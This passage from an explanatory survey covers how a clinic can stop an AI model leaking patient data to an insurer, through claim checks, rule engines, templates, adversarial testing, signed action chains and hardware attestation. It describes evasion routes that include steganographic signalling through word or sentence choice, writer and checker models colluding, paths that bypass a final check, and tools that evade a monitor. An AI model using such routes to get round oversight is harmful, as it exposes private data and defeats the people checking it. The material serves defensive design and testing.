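2. It looks for accepted evidence for each claim.
3. A claim passes if it exactly matches a supported record, is still current and is something this recipient may learn for this purpose.
4. If a claim fails, the model may revise the draft, and the new draft starts again at step 1.

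The clinic could check each letter against only the facts that an insurer is allowed to have. A letter could then say that the patient had a knee operation in June. A sentence saying that she retired last spring would fail, even if it was true and nobody had thought to forbid it.

He and Yu prove that every claim in a released draft meets these conditions, assuming that step 1 finds every claim and that the tests in step 3 are correct. Finding every claim is difficult. For example, "Her knee has been better since she retired" is mainly about the knee, so a system could easily miss the claim that she has retired. He and Yu name such presuppositions as a weakness.

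Their software gave the correct result on all 24 of the cases they wrote for it, blocking 19 unsafe claims and passing five supported ones. A simpler rule that checked only the labels on sources let through 18 of the 19 unsafe claims. But the software can't yet extract claims from prose, so the cases were supplied in structured form. The test therefore covered the lookup but not extraction, which is the step most likely to fail. Even perfect extraction wouldn't stop a compromised model from hiding a date in its choice of synonyms, since every claim in the letter could still be true and permitted.

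### Rules and templates

Ordinary software can do all the checking if the model doesn't write prose. Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *SOCpilot* to check the plans that language models draft for security staff after a cyberattack. They considered putting the policy in the prompt or having a second model judge each plan, but chose a rule engine because it gives the same verdict every time and records which rule it applied.

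The model must answer with a list of actions from a catalogue of five, such as isolating or restoring a computer, and software discards anything else. The engine can then add a missing step, put steps in the required order or remove an action that lacks approval. On 200 real incidents from a financial-sector security centre, it removed 466 unapproved actions, and the plans still covered as many as before of the tasks that human analysts had carried out. Putting the policy text in the prompt was much less reliable. It made one of the two models tested break the rules considerably more often and had only a small effect on the other.

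These incidents triggered only the two approval rules, so the results don't test the other repairs. Barbieri and colleagues also note that the format limits what a plan may contain but doesn't ensure that the plan makes sense. The engine works because it never has to interpret a sentence, so it can't be used on the doctor's letter.

The clinic can often avoid the letter, though, by using a template. Its staff write the sentences once, and trusted code fills the gaps with projected values:

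> We confirm that [name], born in [year], had [operation] here on [date].

If a letter template has six optional sentences, there are 64 possible letters, not counting the values in the gaps, and a lawyer can read them all in an afternoon. The model could signal at most six bits per letter by choosing which sentences to include, and none if code made that choice from the policy key. The gaps must take values from known fields, because a gap labelled "other remarks" would let the model write free text again. He and Yu also use fixed templates when their system has to reply that it has no record or can't answer.

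Templates make dull letters and can't cover unusual cases, but they need no checking model, which matters when an adversary may control that model. The table shows what protection each design retains if its checking model approves everything or, in He and Yu's design, if the model meant to extract the claims omits some.

| Design | What still holds | What can get out |
|---|---|---|
| GuardianAgentFlow | Refusals that fixed rules recognise; the search for listed strings in rewritten requests | The original request after a false "allow", or a paraphrase after a false pass |
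| FlowSeal | The block on listed recipients | Any text, to anyone not on that list |
| Lightcap's approvals | Nobody can swap the approved text for another | Whatever the model approves |
| He and Yu's claim checks | The tests on every claim that the model reports | Claims it leaves out, and anything encoded in the wording |
| SOCpilot | Every rule, since no model does the checking | A plan that follows the rules but is unsuitable |
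| Templates filled by code | The approved sentences and the projections | At most a signal in the choice of sentences |

If the clinic wants more natural letters than a template allows, it can restrict what the writing model receives. Trusted code collects the facts that the insurer is allowed to have, and the model turns them into prose without receiving anything else about the patient. A compromised model could still write something false or rude, so the letter needs a check for accuracy, but the model can't disclose details it never received, such as the patient's birthday. This works only if the facts are already stored in separate fields. If the reason for an operation appears only in the doctor's own words, a person or another model has to read them. A member of staff is probably safer for those letters, as long as there are few enough that the person actually reads each one.

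## Testing the guarantee with the model replaced by an adversary

The release rule should hold whatever the model writes, so the clinic can test it without a model. A tester replaces the model with a small program that returns every output an adversary could choose. The trusted code handles these outputs as if they came from the model, and the tester checks what goes to the insurer.

### Fifteen cases

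The insurer's requests for a date of birth involve three policy keys, one for each purpose. For each key, the stand-in program can return one of the four levels or an invalid output, such as "2, or 3 if urgent". That makes 15 cases, few enough for a person to write out the correct answer for each.

| Purpose | Ceiling | Output 0 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Invalid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
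| Paying a claim | 2 | Fallback | 30 to 39 | 1987 | 1987 | Fallback |
| Research | 1 | Fallback | 30 to 39 | 30 to 39 | 30 to 39 | Fallback |
| Marketing | 0 | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback |

The cases in the table also test whether the mediator is useful. One that never sent anything would leak nothing, but it would fail six of them.

A person should work out the expected answers from the written policy. If the test computes them with the same code it is testing, any mistake in the code will also appear in the expected answers. Oswal's company replaced its 49 empty checks with values people had written by hand. The tester also has to set the computer's clock to a fixed date, or correct code will fail the test once the patient turns 40.

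The tester must then decide what to look for in each reply. A search of the whole message for the day and month, like the one that caught Oswal's faulty projection, finds only the forms of the date the tester thought of.

The tester can find other leaks by running each case twice, once for a patient born on 14 March 1987 and once for a patient born on 2 July 1987. Their records are otherwise identical, and the clock is set to a day when both are 39. The insurer is not allowed to learn the day or month of birth, so the two replies must match exactly. Any difference is a leak, however the code encodes the date. The comparison can't detect a model that signals through its choice of levels, because the stand-in makes the same choice in both runs.

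Finally, the tester should break the code on purpose and confirm that the test fails. Replacing the minimum with a maximum makes several of the 15 cases fail, but removing the validity check may not make any fail. Given "2, or 3 if urgent", the code without the check can't compare text with a number, so it stops with an error and sends the fallback, which is the expected answer.

Given −1, the same broken code would pass −1 on to the projection, which could do harm. If the programmer has put the four projections in a Python list, position −1 means the last item, which is the full date. One invalid value can therefore stand for all the others only if the code treats them alike.

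### When there are too many outputs

Exhaustive testing works for somewhat larger mediators too. With six fields and five possible outputs for each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations per policy key, which a computer can run quickly. But if the code keeps a count, for example to cap requests, the tester also has to try sequences of requests. Two requests give 5¹², or about 244 million combinations, and a third makes the number unmanageable.

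The tester can then have a program generate a large number of random outputs in place of the model's and check that every reply is either the fallback or a projection at or below the ceiling. The program should favour awkward cases such as negative numbers, decimals, empty outputs and outputs that never end.

Random tests can find mistakes but can't establish a guarantee. If a million generated outputs pass, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in a million outputs from that generator would fail. A letter with 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions could still have about 4 × 10²⁴ that fail, and an adversary needs to find only one of them. The guarantee has to come from an argument about the code, like the one for the minimum rule. Random tests then help check that the code matches the argument.

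A system in which one model writes letters and another checks them fails the test. When adversaries replace both models, one can write the patient's birthday into a letter and the other can approve it, so the letter goes out. A template passes because the adversary can choose only among sentences that the clinic has already approved.

The tester can also replace trusted components with an adversary, one at a time. Ma and Schmid list what SecureClaw loses when an adversary takes over each component, which shows what the tester would look for.

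### What a fixed list of attacks measures

The more common test keeps the model in place and runs it against a fixed list of attack prompts. The measured attack success rate applies only to those prompts and that model. In Yang and colleagues' test of GuardianAgentFlow, none of the 180 planted injections succeeded, but this result covers only those texts and a single run of one version of the system. Even if future attacks were drawn at random from the same population as the 180, a true success rate of just under 2% would be consistent with that result.

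Future attacks may not resemble those on a fixed list, and defences have generally done worse against attackers who adapt to them than against such lists. An insurer can reword a letter that fails, but it can't add a sixth column to the clinic's table by changing the wording.

Fixed lists also go out of date when the clinic changes its model, but the 15 cases don't, because the model was never part of the test. The clinic still needs tests with the real model to find out whether it picks a sensible level for an honest request and how often it causes a refusal by writing nonsense.

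### CONTINUITY

In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) applied the same idea to a chain of several components. They founded the security company ZAST.AI and designed both the system and its test.

One concern is that components can work individually but pass information on badly. At the clinic, the policy decision might name "the claims office" as the destination, and another program might turn that name into an email address. If the second program returns the wrong address, a stranger receives the birth year even though the ceiling and projection were right. A digital signature from that program would prove that it supplied the address, but not that the address belongs to the claims office.

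CONTINUITY requires evidence for every step:

1. A trusted issuer signs a grant that limits what the task may do.
2. A signed record gives the source of each value in the proposed action. A value from an untrusted source also needs a signed release for that exact value and field.
3. Each component signs a receipt covering what it received and what it passed on. To change a name into an address, it needs separate evidence from a trusted directory.
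4. A verifier checks the whole chain and issues a permit that works once.
5. Just before the action takes effect, the last component checks the permit again, along with the caller, the exact action and the current policy.

In their evaluation, Zheng and Yang assume that the planner, the part that proposes actions, is hostile, so they write the harmful action themselves instead of running a language model. A model's refusal therefore can't be counted as the system blocking an attack.

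They then inject 32 kinds of fault, including a changed destination, an expired release and a second use of a one-time permit. They repeat each fault in four settings (office email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents), with 20 variations per setting, for 2,560 attacks in total. They add 700 legitimate tasks, 300 of which depend on properly released outside data. Another 200 tasks are ambiguous because they use an outside value that nobody has released.

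Zheng and Yang compared the full system with six incomplete ones that they built for the purpose.

| Protection | Attacks that caused harm | Combinations of fault and setting stopped, of 128 | Ambiguous tasks held for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | None |
| List of allowed tools | 100% | 0 | None |
| Policy check at a gateway | 96.9% | 4 | None |
| Gateway that also checks sources | 84.4% | 20 | All |
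| Permit for the exact final action | 81.3% | 24 | None |
| Gateway and permit together | 65.6% | 44 | All |
| Full system | 0% | 128 | All |

Every version completed all 700 legitimate tasks. The most useful result is that the gateway and permit together, a pairing that looks thorough, failed in about two-thirds of the attacks. Nothing checked the action between the two steps, so a faulty component could change the destination after the gateway had approved the action, and the permit would then cover the changed version exactly.

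The evaluation is closer to 32 different tests than to 2,560. In each incomplete system, the share of attacks that caused harm equals the share of combinations it failed to stop, so the 20 variations of a fault always succeeded or failed together. The number of combinations stopped is also always a multiple of four, which suggests that the setting rarely mattered either. Zheng and Yang warn against reading 0 out of 2,560 as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed, because they chose the faults themselves.

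Zheng and Yang also removed checks one at a time and ran one attack for each of the 128 combinations. Without the record of sources, 24 attacks succeeded, and without the rules on what each component may change, 24 did. Removing the check on the original grant let 16 through. Removing the check that a component never increases its own authority let none through, because other checks stopped the same faults. They point out that this check was redundant in the test, but that the result doesn't show a real system could do without it.

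The full process takes a median of 7.17 milliseconds, not counting the network, the model or permanent storage. The prototype acts in a simulated world in the computer's memory, so the test doesn't cover problems such as an outside service failing halfway through a payment.

### The path that nobody checks

One of the 32 faults is an alternate path, a second route to the outside world that skips the final component. Zheng and Yang use it as a negative control, a case where the protection should fail. If the test had still reported success, they would have known that it couldn't detect harm.

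With mediation switched off, the protection failed and the harmful action took effect immediately, although every signature and permit check on the normal path still worked. Incomplete mediation let through 24 of the 128 combinations, as many as any other single omission. Zheng and Yang also prove in general that one usable path around the final check defeats the guarantee for that kind of action, however good the checks on the other paths are.

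The clinic's 15 cases also can't detect data sent without calling the release function. They could all pass while a forgotten script emails the insurer a spreadsheet of full birth dates every Friday.

To look for such paths, the clinic could switch off the release function for a few weeks and monitor its outgoing network traffic. Anything that still reaches an insurer must be taking another route. This won't reveal a route that nobody uses during that time, such as an old database login, so the clinic also has to list who and what can read the records. Zheng and Yang similarly advise checking every way to cause a given effect, including direct commands to the computer and recovery procedures, not just the tools on the official list.

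### Proving which code is running

Patients and insurers can't run these tests on the clinic's computers, so the clinic could publish its code and perfect test results, then run different software.

Hardware attestation addresses this problem. It uses a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. It works as follows:

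1. When a program loads, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a digest of the program's code. Changing one line of the code changes the measurement.
2. The program processes a request and asks the hardware for a statement containing the measurement and a digest of the request and reply.
3. The hardware signs the statement with a key that the program's operator can't read. The manufacturer or cloud provider vouches for that key.
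4. An outsider computes the measurement from the published code, checks that it matches and verifies the signature.

#### Proof-of-Guardrail

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a system for developers who claim to run a safety check, or guardrail, on an AI agent. The guardrail's code is public and the measurement covers it. The agent loads afterwards, and its workings stay secret. A user can ask for a signed statement about any reply.

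Jin and colleagues tampered with a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, one byte of the signed statement in 100, and the agent's reply in another 100. Verification detected all 210 changes.

The isolated environment made guardrail checks and replies 25% to 38% slower than on an ordinary server. Each statement took about a tenth of a second to produce and 5 milliseconds to verify. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small machine that would otherwise have been enough, mainly because the whole environment has to fit in memory. For a service that answers insurers' letters, a clinic could easily tolerate the delay and afford the server.

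The statement proves that the guardrail ran, but the guardrail may still be poor. In Jin and colleagues' own test, the content filter caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and build an agent that gets past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

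The statement also does not cover the content filter's model, which ran on an outside company's servers. The measured code shows which service it called and how, but the user has to trust that service to run the right model.

Another problem is that the measurement doesn't cover the secret agent. If the agent could run commands inside the isolated environment, it might gain another path around the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to load only text, such as instructions for a model, and no executable code.

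If the clinic's table of ceilings loaded after the measurement, the clinic could prove that it ran the published release function while using a different table. The signed statement therefore needs to include a digest of the table.

#### KNOX

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) does attest the policy. They designed it for regulatory sandboxes, controlled environments in which regulators observe an AI system before it goes on the market. The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one. A company using KNOX can prove to several regulators how its agent behaved without showing them the model's weights.

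For each task, a planning model reads the user's request before the agent sees any outside text. It writes a policy manifest listing the expected tool calls in order, the applicable regulations, the conditions for stopping and the permitted system calls (requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or a network connection). A monitor compares each of the agent's actions with the manifest and blocks any that don't match.

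The monitor records every action and decision in a chain of digests, so leaving out or reordering an entry changes the final digest. The hardware signs that digest once for the whole run, and each regulator can then check the record independently.

KNOX itself added less than 1% to the running time. That figure isn't comparable with the 25% to 38% for Proof-of-Guardrail, because Duddu and colleagues measured it against a model already running in an isolated environment. They cite earlier benchmarks in which the environment itself added less than 7%.

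Duddu and colleagues also tested whether forbidden system calls could bypass the monitor. An agent can attempt a forbidden call through the monitor, or a tool can make one from inside its own code, where the monitor can't observe it. In 100 test cases, the monitor stopped every forbidden call attempted through it but only 48% of those made inside tools, or 74% overall. Adding restrictions in the operating system raised the total to 100%. The signed statement doesn't directly show that those restrictions were in place, so the researchers propose extending the measurement to cover them.

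Regulations such as the EU's data protection law are too complex for an exact comparison, so KNOX uses another language model to judge whether each disclosure complies. Its accuracy depended on which model acted as the agent.

| Agent's model | Improper disclosures blocked | Proper disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

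With Gemma as the agent, nearly one improper disclosure in five got through. The record would still have been valid, because it proves which judge ran and what it decided, but not that the decision was right. Similarly, a regulator can confirm that a particular planning model derived the manifest from a particular request, but the manifest may still misrepresent the request. KNOX also assumes that the request is harmless, but at the clinic it may come from the adversary.

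Attestation also depends on the hardware. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who controls the host computer might infer secrets from timing or patterns of memory use, and they do not consider attacks by anyone with physical access to the machine. The clinic's staff may well have that access if the server is in its basement.

For a date of birth, the clinic could publish the release function, the table of ceilings and the 15 cases, and attach a signed statement to each reply. The insurer could then run the cases itself and confirm that the same code and table had produced the answer it received. Every signature would still be valid if the table wrongly allowed marketing staff to receive birth years, or if the forgotten script emailed its spreadsheet from another computer on a Friday.
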